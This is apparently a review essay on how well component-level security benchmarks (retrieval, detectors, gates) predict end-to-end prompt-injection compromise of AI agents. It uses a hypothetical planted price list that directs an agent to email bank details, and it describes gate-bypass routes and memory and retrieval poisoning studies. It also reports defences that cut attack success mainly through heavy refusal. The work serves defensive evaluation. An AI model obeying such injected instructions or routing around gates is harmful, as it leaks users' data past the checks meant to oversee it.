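# How well component-level security benchmarks predict end-to-end compromise of AI agents

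## What is measured when an AI agent's security is tested?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as email, files, databases or a web browser, and reading the results. An outsider who manages to influence the agent can use those tools against its user, for example to leak records, move money or delete files. Researchers test for this in two broad ways. An end-to-end measurement runs the whole agent and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved in the agent's environment. A component-level measurement scores one part of the agent on its own, such as the search tool that fetches documents or the filter that screens them. Many published benchmarks are component-level, but people who deploy agents want to know how often an attacker could make the whole system do harm. It is not obvious when component-level scores predict how often that would happen.

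### How an agent handles a request

A plain chatbot receives a question and writes an answer, while an agent works in a loop. The software around the model assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a list of available tools. The model reads this text and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. If the model produces a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

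Surveys divide the loop into different numbers of steps. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) count six, of which two are optional (retrieval from a document store and explicit reasoning before acting). In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) count eight, including planning and a "reflection" stage in which the agent evaluates its own output, and they note that simple tool-calling agents skip both. In both versions, the tool results end up in the same running text as the user's request.

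That shared text makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read while working for its user, such as an email, a product review, a web page or a shared file. The hidden text is the payload, and the channel that carries it is the entry point (many papers say "attack surface"). Conventional programs can give different inputs separate interfaces, but a language model works directly on text and, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues observed in *AgentDojo* (2024), has no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Developers put markers between the pieces, but according to Wang and colleagues the model still processes the whole as one sequence, so it can mistake a sentence in a tool result for one from the user. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls the outcome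 "principal trust inversion", meaning that most agents treat content from the outside world as highly trusted although it is the least trustworthy thing they read.

### One attack, from document to email

In a hypothetical case, a furniture maker uses an agent for purchasing. The agent can search a store of supplier documents, look up the company's account records and send email. Suppliers upload their own files, and an attacker has uploaded a price list with an extra paragraph that tells any assistant reading the file to email the buyer's bank details to a "verification" address before doing anything else. A clerk asks the agent to summarise that supplier's payment terms.

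The agent calls its search tool, which returns the five documents most similar to the query. If the price list is not among them, the attack fails. A test of this retrieval layer reports how often planted documents are returned, usually as precision (the share of returned documents that are malicious) and recall (the share of planted documents that are returned).

Suppose the price list is retrieved. A detector then classifies it as malicious or clean before the model acts on it. The detector's miss rate is the share of malicious documents that it labels clean. Papers often call this the false negative rate and report it alongside the false positive rate, the share of clean documents that the detector wrongly flags. In this example, the detector labels the price list clean, so the payload enters the text that the model reads, a condition known as exposure.

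The model may now ignore the paragraph, warn the clerk about it, or follow it. Testers report two numbers for this layer. One is the share of written replies that comply with the injected instruction, which they can measure without giving the model any tools. The other is the share of runs in which the model issues the attacker's tool call. In the supplier case, the attack takes two calls, because the agent must look up the bank details before it can email them.

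A gate is a check that can block a tool call, such as sending the proposed email, before it runs. It might be a fixed rule against writing to unknown addresses, or a second model that reviews each action. A gate is also measured by its miss rate, the share of harmful proposed calls that it lets through, but authors do not always report it. *StepGuard* (2026) inserts a guard model just before tool execution and measures how often attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes with the guard in place. Each of those figures describes a particular pairing of agent and gate, not the gate's own miss rate.

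Finally, the agent sends the email. An end-to-end test checks the simulated outbox for a message to the attacker's address that contains the bank details. The share of attempts that produce such a message is the end-to-end attack success rate (ASR).

These numbers have different denominators. The retrieval figure is a share of queries or documents, the detector's is a share of malicious items in a test set, the model's is a share of runs in which the payload was already in its context, and the gate's is a share of harmful calls proposed upstream. Estimating the end-to-end compromise rate from them requires arithmetic and assumptions about how the layers depend on each other.

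### What the main benchmarks count

*INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) starts partway through the agent's loop. It assumes that the agent has already called the right tool for its user, and gives the model a prewritten tool result that contains the payload. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one "review" is an instruction to book an appointment. The benchmark has 1,054 such cases, which combine 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. An attack succeeds if the model's next action is to call the tool that the attacker's instruction calls for. Data theft succeeds only if the model fetches the private data and then sends it to the attacker. GPT-4 simulates the tool's response between those two steps.

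Two smaller choices affect what the rate means. About 30% of the machine-written attacker instructions lacked some detail that the tool required, so the agent would have stopped to ask for it, and Zhan and colleagues filled in the gaps by hand. They also excluded malformed model outputs from the headline rate. Both choices are reasonable for testing whether a model follows a payload, but they remove ways in which a real attack would fail. Applied to the supplier document, this test would skip the search and the detector, and it would record a success at the request to send, before any gate had approved or blocked it.

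AgentDojo covers more of the route. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments (an office workspace, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank) whose contents change as the agent works. The agent chooses its own tools and may need many calls. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each a user task paired with an attacker's goal; *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) already works with 949 pairs. After each run a fixed function inspects the environment to see, for example, whether money moved. The designers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well. They report three figures:

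- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present
- utility under attack, the share of security cases in which it still completes the user's task without adversarial side effects
- targeted ASR, the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal comes about

AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary user request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that this provides a baseline for what the agent can achieve. The baseline helps distinguish an agent that resists an attack from one that could not have carried out the attacker's goal.

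Even so, AgentDojo's end-to-end tests largely take the agent's exposure to the payload as given. Every task comes with a known correct sequence of tool calls, which AgentDojo uses to put payloads where the agent will look. For the supplier document, AgentDojo would test what happens once the price list is open, but not how likely the search was to return it.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers ten scenarios, more than 400 tools and 27 methods of attack and defence. Attacks enter through the user's prompt, tool results, memory and the system prompt. An attack succeeds when the agent uses the attacker's tools, which the threat model allows the attacker to add to the agent's toolkit. The tools are simulated, so the attack success rate (ASR) measures simulated tool use. ASB reports false negative and false positive rates for detectors separately from ASR.

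Retrieval-poisoning tests use a different criterion for success. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues plant five texts per question in databases of millions of documents and check whether the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The main experiments involve no tool calls; an attack succeeds if the chosen answer appears as a string in the reply. Retrieval is scored separately, which is useful because a text can be retrieved without producing the attacker's answer. On one dataset, a planted text that only repeated the question was always retrieved but produced that answer for only 3% of questions. In the furniture maker's case, an attack would count as a success if a clerk read false payment terms in the reply, even though no email had been sent.

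### One name for several events

All four groups call their result an attack success rate (ASR). In a survey by Shahriar and colleagues, 66 of the 86 papers on threats to agents report ASR or an equivalent score as their main result, but they define it differently. Some count a success if any one of several prompts works. Some count retrieval as a success, some count an intermediate step, and some count the finished attack. The papers also often use different denominators or don't state them.

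The starkest case involves agents that store records of past requests and reuse them as examples. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can get bad records into a shared store by asking suitably worded questions. The paper's "injection success rate", which averages 98.2%, is the share of the attacker's own queries for which the agent produced the planted reasoning, so that the record could go into memory. In the supplier case, the equivalent would be a count of the poisoned price lists that were filed. A separate "attack success rate", which averages 76.8%, covers whether the agent later acts on the record for another user. It counts later responses that contain the attacker's reasoning steps, such as a claim that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's name, but doesn't measure whether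 harm resulted.

The gap can be much wider than that. For AgentPoison, an attack that plants trigger-linked records in an agent's memory or knowledge base, Shahriar and colleagues cite a retrieval success rate of 81.2% and an end-to-end rate of 62.6%. For WASP, a benchmark of web-browsing agents, they cite a fivefold difference: up to 85.7% at the intermediate stage, where the agent has at some point been diverted towards the attacker's task, against 16.7% for attacks carried through to the end. Identical figures can also measure different events. Agent Security Bench reports an average ASR of 84.30% for its strongest attack across 13 models, and an unrelated paper on hijacking agents' actions reports 84.30% across three application areas.

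Some newer work reports both stages. *ANGLER* (2026), another web-agent benchmark, measures engagement with injected content separately from completion of the attacker's goal. For pop-ups, the rates are 52.4% and 17.1%, respectively.

A second omission, harder to repair after the fact, is utility under attack. Of the 66 papers with a headline success rate, only 19 also report a utility figure measured under the same attack. Without one, a reader cannot tell a well-defended agent from a useless one. Of the 13 models Zhang and colleagues tested, Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average ASR, 19% compared with 56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with no attack present it completed none of its assigned tasks, while Claude completed all of them. Measuring utility under attack also shows when a defence stops the attacker by abandoning the user's task. Some benchmarks still ship without this measure. *Heads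 of Security* (2026) had to add its own to an email-assistant test that recorded only whether the attack worked.

Results are also hard to compare across papers. Shahriar and colleagues found 124 distinct benchmarks or datasets in the threat literature, 93 of which appear in only one paper. Coverage is uneven too: of 25 benchmarking papers, 14 test attacks that arrive through tool responses and one tests persistent memory. Shahriar and colleagues' first recommendation is that authors state the success condition and denominator of every rate, and report the end-to-end figure beside any retrieval or intermediate one.

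## What would it mean for a component score to predict compromise?

Suppose the furniture maker's detector misses 20% of the malicious documents in a published benchmark. The security team could use that figure in four ways. It could treat the figure, or something calculated from it, as an estimate of how often attackers will get the whole agent to do harm. It could use it to choose between two agents, assuming that the one with the better detector is safer. It could conclude that adding the detector will reduce successful attacks, without saying by how much. Or it could treat 20% as a ceiling on the rate of successful attacks, reasoning that an attack has to get past the detector before it can do anything. People call all four uses prediction, but they require different evidence, and a score can be adequate for one without being adequate for the others.

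### Rate, ranking, direction and ceiling

Estimating the rate of compromise requires calibration. If component scores imply that 5% of attacks will succeed, then about 5% should succeed against the whole agent, across many agents and many batches of attacks. Safety benchmarks seldom come with such a check. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions, which benchmark makers tend to treat as probabilities. Estimating a rate in deployment also requires knowing how often the tested situation comes up, so the paper proposes multiplying a model's failure rate by the prevalence of that kind of request in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hateful ones, which by this method gives roughly 1 and 7 failures per 100,000 real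 queries. The method suits ordinary users better than attackers, because attackers will send more of the requests that succeed.

A weaker claim is that component scores rank agents correctly, which they could do even if every score were wrong by a factor of ten. Testing this claim requires scoring many agents on both the component test and the end-to-end test, then comparing the two orderings with a rank correlation such as Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ. Both equal +1 for identical orderings, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. Even two tests of the same layer can produce different rankings. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) scored fifteen detectors on two sets of injected text and found a τ of 0.01 between the rankings. Liu ran no agents, so the result concerns only detection, but at most one of two unrelated rankings can closely match how agents using those detectors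 would rank on end-to-end compromise.

Showing whether a defence raises or lowers the rate of compromise requires running the same agent on the same attacks with and without the defence, and counting the attacks whose outcome changes. A better component score isn't enough, because a miss rate counts every missed attack equally, whether or not it would succeed. Suppose 30 of 100 malicious documents would succeed if the model read them. An old detector misses 20 documents, of which 3 succeed, and its replacement misses 10, of which 6 succeed. The replacement halves the miss rate but doubles the number of successful attacks.

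An end-to-end improvement can also depend little on how well the component does its job. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied guardrails that forecast the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. Across seven models and two environments, giving the forecasts a larger role did not steadily improve safety, and safety gains could persist even when the forecasts were corrupted. A benchmark of forecasting accuracy would have predicted neither result well.

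For a layer's miss rate to be a ceiling on the compromise rate, someone has to prove that no attack can bypass the layer, and the miss rate has to hold for any attack an adversary might send. Benchmarks usually establish neither. A miss rate measured with fixed attacks is closer to a floor than a ceiling. Liu, for example, used the fixed attacks that come with public benchmarks and points out that an attacker who targeted a particular detector would lower its detection rate further.

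### Construct, content and predictive validity

Construct validity, a term from psychology and the social sciences, is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of agent runs from unsafe ones, is an example of how a benchmark can fall short on this. Its main score, F1, combines precision and recall for the label "unsafe" and gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall and 52.7% precision, for an F1 of 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that this program outscores five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

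Content validity is the degree to which a test's items represent the situations it is supposed to cover. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined prompts from a published study of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do something that its developer trained it to refuse. The study listed ten of its prompts as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. On a close reading, answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be harmless. A high "attack success rate" on such a set therefore counts some acceptable answers as successful attacks. Detector benchmarks can have a similar problem with format. Many contain prompts or plain documents, while a detector inside an agent has to screen the records, lists and confirmation messages that tools return.

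Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a separate outcome, here the compromise of the whole agent. A detector test could measure detection accurately on realistic documents and still fail to predict compromise, because the model might ignore the attacks that the detector misses, or attackers might use a channel that the detector doesn't screen. Conversely, a score might track compromise only because newer models do better on both the component test and the end-to-end test. The forecast would then fail for a new model that improved on only one of them.

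### When two attack success rates are comparable

It helps to know when two ASRs are comparable before asking whether one predicts the other. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, they are comparable if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and the test measures those quantities accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a drug trial. A new treatment isn't shown to be better than an old one just because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old one's three-year rate.

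Jailbreak researchers sometimes make that kind of comparison. One paper reported an ASR of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for another, GCG. The GCG figure came from one response per request. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers drew 392 responses per request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if it passed. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each try, at least one of 392 tries will work about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that repetition alone can raise the ASR. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output more random, and for 83% of the requests at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests and model with one try per request.

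Even when the target quantities match, the judge can distort the comparison. A judge here is whatever decides whether an attack succeeded: a person, a fixed rule or a language model. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share h of the real successes and wrongly credits a share f of the failures, the ASR that it produces will on average be

h × α + f × (1 − α).

A judge can be right 80% of the time on each of two systems and still report different attack success rates (ASRs) for them, even if the true rate is 50% for both. If the judge marks 76% of successful attacks (h) and 16% of failed attacks (f) as successes on one system, the reported ASR is 46%. If h is 90% and f is 30% on the other, the reported ASR is 60%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem. Changing the judge can also reverse which system has the higher ASR. Chouldechova and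 colleagues cite a jailbreak that a rule-based judge scored at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

In the supplier document example, the attack succeeds only if the attacker receives the bank details. Tests that score the model's written replies or proposed calls use different success criteria, so component and end-to-end rates estimate different quantities even when both tests are well made. A component rate can still be useful evidence, but predicting the end-to-end rate from it requires a calculation that relates the two.

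### The end-to-end rate as a chain

Four things must happen for the planted price list to do its damage. The search returns it (R), the detector labels it clean (D), the model proposes the attacker's email (M), and the gate lets the email go (G). If there is no other way for the attack to succeed, its probability is

P(harm) = P(R) × P(D | R) × P(M | R, D) × P(G | R, D, M).

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(D | R) is the detector's miss rate among planted documents that the search returned. This formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds whether or not the layers are independent. It is exact as long as each factor describes only the attacks that got through everything before it.

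Component benchmarks usually report isolated rates instead, P(D), P(M) and P(G), each measured over its own set of test cases. A detector's published miss rate comes from a fixed collection of malicious texts, whether or not a search would have returned them. *INJECAGENT* and AgentDojo rates measured without a detector include payloads that a detector would have removed. Testers can score a gate on a prepared list of harmful calls, including many that no hijacked model would have proposed.

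The difference can be large. For example, the search always returned one kind of PoisonedRAG text, but that kind rarely worked. Multiplying its perfect retrieval rate by the high compliance rate of another kind would give a success rate for an attack that nobody had carried out.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports a rare measurement of how often a model follows injected instructions that a detector missed. Biswas placed about 210 injected instructions in emails and tables, scored them with three detectors, and then gave all of them, caught or missed, to two small open models with a request to summarise. The larger model followed 41% of the instructions overall. It followed 38% of those that the detector ProtectAI-v2 missed and 46% of those it caught. For the larger version of Prompt-Guard-2, it followed 44% of the missed instructions and 37% of the caught ones. With samples of this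 size, neither difference is distinguishable from chance.

When the conditional and isolated rates are this close, multiplying the isolated rates gives a good estimate of the combined rate. ProtectAI-v2 missed 68% of the instructions, and 41% worked on the model, so multiplication predicts that 28% would do both. The measured share was 26%. In all six pairings of detector and model, the product is within about two percentage points of the measured value. Biswas also found that the detectors respond mostly to harmful wording, which may explain why they were no better at catching the instructions that work. These results support multiplying the rates, but the models had no tools, and most of the instructions asked for odd output, such as emoji or a different language. Both the detector and the model might react more strongly to an instruction to send money.

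### A worked example with four layers

Give the furniture maker's agent the following isolated rates. The search returns 60% of planted documents, the detector misses 20%, the model obeys 30%, and the gate misses 10%. If the layers are independent, each conditional rate equals its isolated rate and the chain becomes a plain product:

0.60 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0036, or 0.36%.

Out of 10,000 planted price lists, the search returns 6,000, the detector lets 1,200 of those through, the model obeys 360, and the gate passes 36.

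Without independence, the same four rates are compatible with any end-to-end rate from 0 to 10%. Suppose we test each layer separately on the same 100 price lists, and submit each list's intended email to the gate whether or not the model would have written it. The gate lets ten emails through, so at most ten attacks can succeed. If the search returns those ten price lists, the detector misses them and the model obeys them, all ten attacks succeed and the end-to-end rate is 10%. But the ten could also all be among the 80 price lists that the detector catches, in which case no attack succeeds.

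In general, the upper limit is the smallest of the rates. The lower limit is their sum minus one less than the number of layers, or zero if that is negative. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. Here the sum is 1.2, far below the 3 it would have to exceed, so the lower limit is zero. It rises above zero only for an agent with weak layers throughout. For example, if the rates were 95%, 90%, 90% and 85%, at least 60% of attacks would have to succeed, however the layers overlapped. For a well-defended agent, we can't conclude from isolated rates that any attacks get through.

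Where the true figure falls between the limits depends on whether the same attacks defeat several layers. Suppose that half of the price lists carry crude payloads and half carry subtle ones. The detector misses 2% of the crude payloads and 38% of the subtle ones, while the gate misses 1% and 19%. The averages are still 20% and 10%, and the two checks err independently within each half. The joint miss rate is 3.6%, not the 2% that multiplying the averages would give, because most payloads that get past the detector are subtle, and the gate is worse at catching those. With the search and the model unchanged, the end-to-end rate rises from 0.36% to 0.65%. If an attacker sends only subtle payloads, it rises to 1.3%.

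Dependence can also help the defender. Blunt commands may be the most likely to work on the model but also easy for a detector to spot. The payloads that get past the detector would then be mostly weak. If the model followed only 10% of them, and the other rates stayed the same, the end-to-end rate would fall to 0.12%.

A single conditional measurement narrows the range. Suppose the team tests the gate on the calls that the agent proposes after attacks have passed the search, the detector and the model, and finds that it misses 10% of them. The detector lets through at most 20% of attacks, so the end-to-end rate is at most 10% of 20%, or 2%. The range is five times narrower than before, even though the gate's score is the same.

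All of these limits assume that the four rates apply to the same attacks. If the detector's rate comes from one benchmark and the gate's from another, the rates for the attacker's payloads may be quite different, and even the range from 0 to 10% may not hold.

### When an attack has a second route

The 10% ceiling also depends on every attack having to pass the gate. Suppose the gate checks outgoing email, but the agent can also open web pages. An attacker could use a payload that instructs the agent to open a link to the attacker's site with the bank details in the URL, which would bypass the gate. If the other layers are independent, the end-to-end rate becomes 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 3.6%, ten times the original estimate. The upper limit rises to the detector's 20%.

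If the payload can also arrive in an ordinary email that the agent reads without search or screening, the detector no longer helps either, and only the model's 30% remains. The gate would still miss 10% of the harmful calls in its own benchmark. Testing the gate more thoroughly would not uncover the problem, which lies in how the developers connected the parts.

Some harm can occur without any of the security failures in the chain. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing whole AI systems, uses a similar chain, from a defined failure to the harm that remains after the controls have acted. It credits the idea to earlier work by Srivastava and Sah, who assumed that harm requires a failure, and adds that harm can also come from misuse or from a system behaving as intended. For example, a clerk might read false payment terms in an agent's accurate summary of an attacker's document and pay the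 wrong account by hand, even though the agent never proposed a harmful call. To claim a ceiling, a team has to list the ways harm could occur and show that the layer covers all of them.

### Correlations across many agents

The most direct evidence for the ranking claim would be a study that correlated component scores with end-to-end compromise across many agents. Searches of the preprint literature turned up no such study. The partial substitutes mostly compare one safety benchmark with another.

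Wang, Han and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They correlated how well a model recognises safe records in R-Judge with how safely it behaves in AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. With seven models the correlation was −0.64, meaning that models better at recognising safe records tended to behave less safely. With 18 models it was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Studies of only five or six agents cannot establish a ranking claim, even with a strong correlation.

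The strongest link in the study was between AgentHarm and a text-only jailbreak test. Across 19 models, the correlation was +0.72 after adjusting for scores on general-knowledge tests, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Although AgentHarm tests agents and the jailbreak test uses only text, both measure whether a model complies with a harmful request from its own user. The same jailbreak test had a correlation of only +0.21 with resistance to injected instructions in *INJECAGENT*, too small to distinguish from zero in that sample. A good text score may therefore be some evidence about misuse by users but little evidence about hijacking by outsiders.

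Comparing *INJECAGENT* with AgentDojo, which covers more of the agent's loop, would address this question most directly. Only five models in the study had AgentDojo results, and the comparison was inconclusive.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested twelve newer models on AgentDojo, *INJECAGENT*, AgentHarm and a test of whether agents break rules to meet a target. The four rankings barely agreed, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Most of the benchmarks cover different risks, so we can learn little about components from this disagreement. The AgentDojo results also look odd. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on *INJECAGENT*, while Grok 4.20, the least safe model on AgentHarm, is the safest on AgentDojo.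 A reversed scoring direction would produce this pattern. Li and colleagues regard the 100% figures as genuine because the rankings are consistent across most of AgentDojo's environments, but the rankings would be just as consistent if the scoring were reversed.

A proper study would need more agents than any of these. Wang, Han and colleagues estimate that with about 19 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was around 0.62 or stronger. By the standard approximation, detecting a true correlation of 0.4 with the same reliability would take close to 50 agents. Combining six models with four detectors and two gates would give 48 configurations, but those that share a model would not be fully independent observations.

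## Does poisoned retrieval or memory predict a harmful outcome?

Without a study that correlates component scores with compromise across many agents, the best evidence comes from experiments that follow the same attacks through two or more stages. Retrieval is a good place to start because it comes first in the chain and many researchers have attacked it. Long-term memory is similar, except that the agent's own software writes the records it later retrieves.

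### What a retrieval score counts

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents to read when it answers a question, so it can use information that is newer or more specialised than its training data. An embedding model first converts every document in a collection into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. The retriever then converts the question in the same way, ranks the documents by their similarity to it, and passes the top k (often five) to the model with the question.

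*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) reports three typical retrieval scores: the share of questions for which at least one planted document is among the top k results, the share for which a planted document ranks first, and the average share of the top k results that are planted. All three are determined before the model generates an answer. They depend on how closely a document resembles the question, which has little to do with whether the model's answer will reflect the document's claims.

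### Higher rank, fewer changed answers

Lu and colleagues compared five attacks on question-answering systems: PoisonedRAG, two versions of an attack called CorruptRAG, AuthChain, and their own ToxicRAG. Each attack could plant one document per question. The questions came from three public datasets, 100 from each, and four small models answered them. A language model acting as judge counted a success if the answer adopted the attacker's claim and the answer without planted documents had not. The results for Llama 3 8B, in percent of questions, were:

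| Attack | Natural Questions: planted text first | Natural Questions: answer changed | HotpotQA: planted text first | HotpotQA: answer changed | MS-MARCO: planted text first | MS-MARCO: answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 90 | 32 | 100 | 27 | 79 | 37 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85 | 47 | 95 | 43 | 71 | 28 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 74 | 73 | 90 | 63 | 73 | 58 |
| AuthChain | 65 | 83 | 92 | 69 | 62 | 53 |
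| ToxicRAG | 47 | 88 | 71 | 80 | 61 | 62 |

On Natural Questions, ranking the attacks by how high they placed in the retrieval results gives the exact reverse of ranking them by how many answers they changed (Kendall's τ = −1). The correlation is also negative on HotpotQA (−0.8) and MS-MARCO (−0.4). A security team that prioritized attacks by first place in the retrieval results would have put PoisonedRAG first on all three datasets and ToxicRAG last.

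Lu and colleagues claim no statistical significance, and they caution that each figure comes from a single run and that the attacks may have been tested on different samples of questions. In a separate test with the same nominal settings, ToxicRAG changed 71% of answers on Natural Questions instead of 88%. That 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's five-point lead over AuthChain. Noise of that size could change which attacks rank highest, but it's unlikely to explain the 56-point gap between ToxicRAG and PoisonedRAG.

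All five attacks' 100% retrieval scores on Natural Questions mean little, because the searchable collection held only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside the 100 planted ones. Five documents drawn from it at random would include a planted one about 95% of the time. The measure also counts a hit when the planted document was written for a different question. The MS-MARCO scores are more informative because the planted documents competed with 9,139 genuine passages. There, PoisonedRAG got a planted document into the top five for 88% of questions and changed 37% of the answers, while ToxicRAG got one into the top five for 66% and changed 62% of the answers.

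Retrieval scores seem to predict attack success better when the attack stays the same and the retriever changes. With four retrievers on Natural Questions, a planted ToxicRAG document ranked first for 39%, 41%, 65% and 73% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 68%, 71%, 79% and 79%, respectively. The pattern was weaker on the other two datasets, and these results also come from single runs. A retriever that ranks a given malicious text lower plausibly reduces harm somewhat, even though rank is a poor guide to which text will do the most damage.

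An attack can also mostly fail even when retrieval of the poison is perfect. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes an attack on a system that answers questions about UK building rules. With one planted passage per question, the system retrieved the poison every time. Even with five, the attack replaced the correct value with the attacker's in only 33 of 150 answers. On the open web, retrieval itself is uncertain. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) points out that agents that search repeatedly, in wording the attacker can't predict, may never load a particular page, however relevant it is.

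### Errors prevented and errors introduced

Adding a defence makes the outcome harder to interpret, because the defence can make answers better or worse. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) had a model answer each question with clean and with poisoned retrieval, each with the defence off and on. They kept the question, the attacker's target answer, the model and its settings the same across all four conditions.

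Under poisoned retrieval, let P be the share of questions where the defence removes the target answer, and J the share where the target answer appears only with the defence on. The net reduction is P − J. Dahal and Xiong argue that the usual evaluation counts only the attacks a defence stops, and so omits J.

In one experiment, each of 100 HotpotQA questions had one planted PoisonedRAG passage, and string matching counted an attack as successful if the target string appeared anywhere in the answer. Without a defence, 60 attacks succeeded. The TrustRAG defence, which filters suspicious passages and then has the model resolve conflicts with its own knowledge, prevented 20 of these successes but introduced 20 others, leaving the total at 60. A second defence, KeywordAgg, prevented 15 and introduced 15. Instructing the model to be careful about unreliable evidence prevented 7 and introduced 19,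 which raised the total to 72.

Subtracting the clean rate from the poisoned rate to isolate the effect of poisoning can also mislead. The difference is 60 − 17 = 43 points without TrustRAG and 60 − 29 = 31 with it. This 12-point drop comes entirely from more target answers on clean retrieval, since the poisoned rate is the same with and without TrustRAG.

### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

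String matching doesn't distinguish an answer that accepts the attacker's claim from one that warns against it. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers that TrustRAG had changed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 cases where the defense appeared to prevent a harmful answer, but only 6 of the 20 where it appeared to introduce one. In the other 14, the defended answer mentioned the attacker's claim but questioned or rejected it.

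The language model GPT-4o mini then judged whether each of the same saved answers endorsed the target. String matching had counted 60 successful attacks out of 100 both with and without TrustRAG, while GPT-4o mini counted 35 without it and 11 with it. On Natural Questions, the two scoring methods ranked TrustRAG and another defence, KeywordAgg, in opposite orders. String matching counted 46 successful attacks against TrustRAG and 42 against KeywordAgg, while GPT-4o mini counted 7 and 20.

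The judge reached no verdict on 9 of the undefended HotpotQA answers and 10 of the defended ones. Even if all 10 undecided answers with TrustRAG were endorsements, its count would be 21, still well below the undefended count of 35. In a blinded audit, people agreed with the judge on 64 of the 69 outputs for which it gave a definite yes or no on endorsement. The fall is therefore probably real, but TrustRAG may have achieved it by making answers vaguer, which would also reduce endorsement of true claims. When Dahal and Xiong checked TrustRAG's answers to 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge couldn't determine whether 147 of them were correct.

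String matching can also miss successful attacks, because some evaluators count an attack as a failure whenever the correct answer appears in the reply. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes a case where the attacker's answer contained the correct one as a substring, so this rule recorded a successful defence even though the reply endorsed the false claim. Because string matching can either overcount or undercount successful attacks, no fixed correction can convert a string-match rate into an endorsement rate.

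Refusals can also lower attack success rates. He's building-rules system reached very low rates with a layer that checked each answer against its cited evidence. Every configuration with that layer refused 69–80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean questions fell by up to 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, the layer never marked an answer as contradicted by the evidence, only as unconfirmed, so an attack success rate of zero here is very weak evidence that the system can recognise poison.

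### One planted passage or five

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that inspect the retrieved passages and make the system decline to answer if something looks wrong. The two best detectors use differences among the passages' similarity scores. When set to flag about 1% of clean cases, each caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA that used one planted passage per question, but neither caught any of the 96 successful attacks that used five.

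Detection collapsed because the five planted passages per question filled all five places in the results, leaving no genuine text for them to stand out from. Even with the threshold loosened to flag 20% of clean cases, none of the six detectors in the study caught more than 4 of the 96. On Natural Questions, the two best detectors caught about half of the successful attacks with one planted passage, but only 1 of 92 with five. These detectors screened documents for a question-answering system, so the figures don't carry over directly to detectors placed in front of agents with tools.

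TrustRAG showed the opposite pattern. Measured by string matching, it made no net difference against one planted passage but cut successes from 96 to 32 against five. A benchmark would therefore favour the detector if it planted one passage and TrustRAG if it planted five. An attacker who knows the defence and can plant up to five passages would plant five against the detector, for 96 successes out of 100, and one against TrustRAG, for 60. A component score measured at a single attack strength applies only to that strength, so a test meant to predict compromise has to cover the range of strengths available to an attacker and report the worst result.

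### From storage to action

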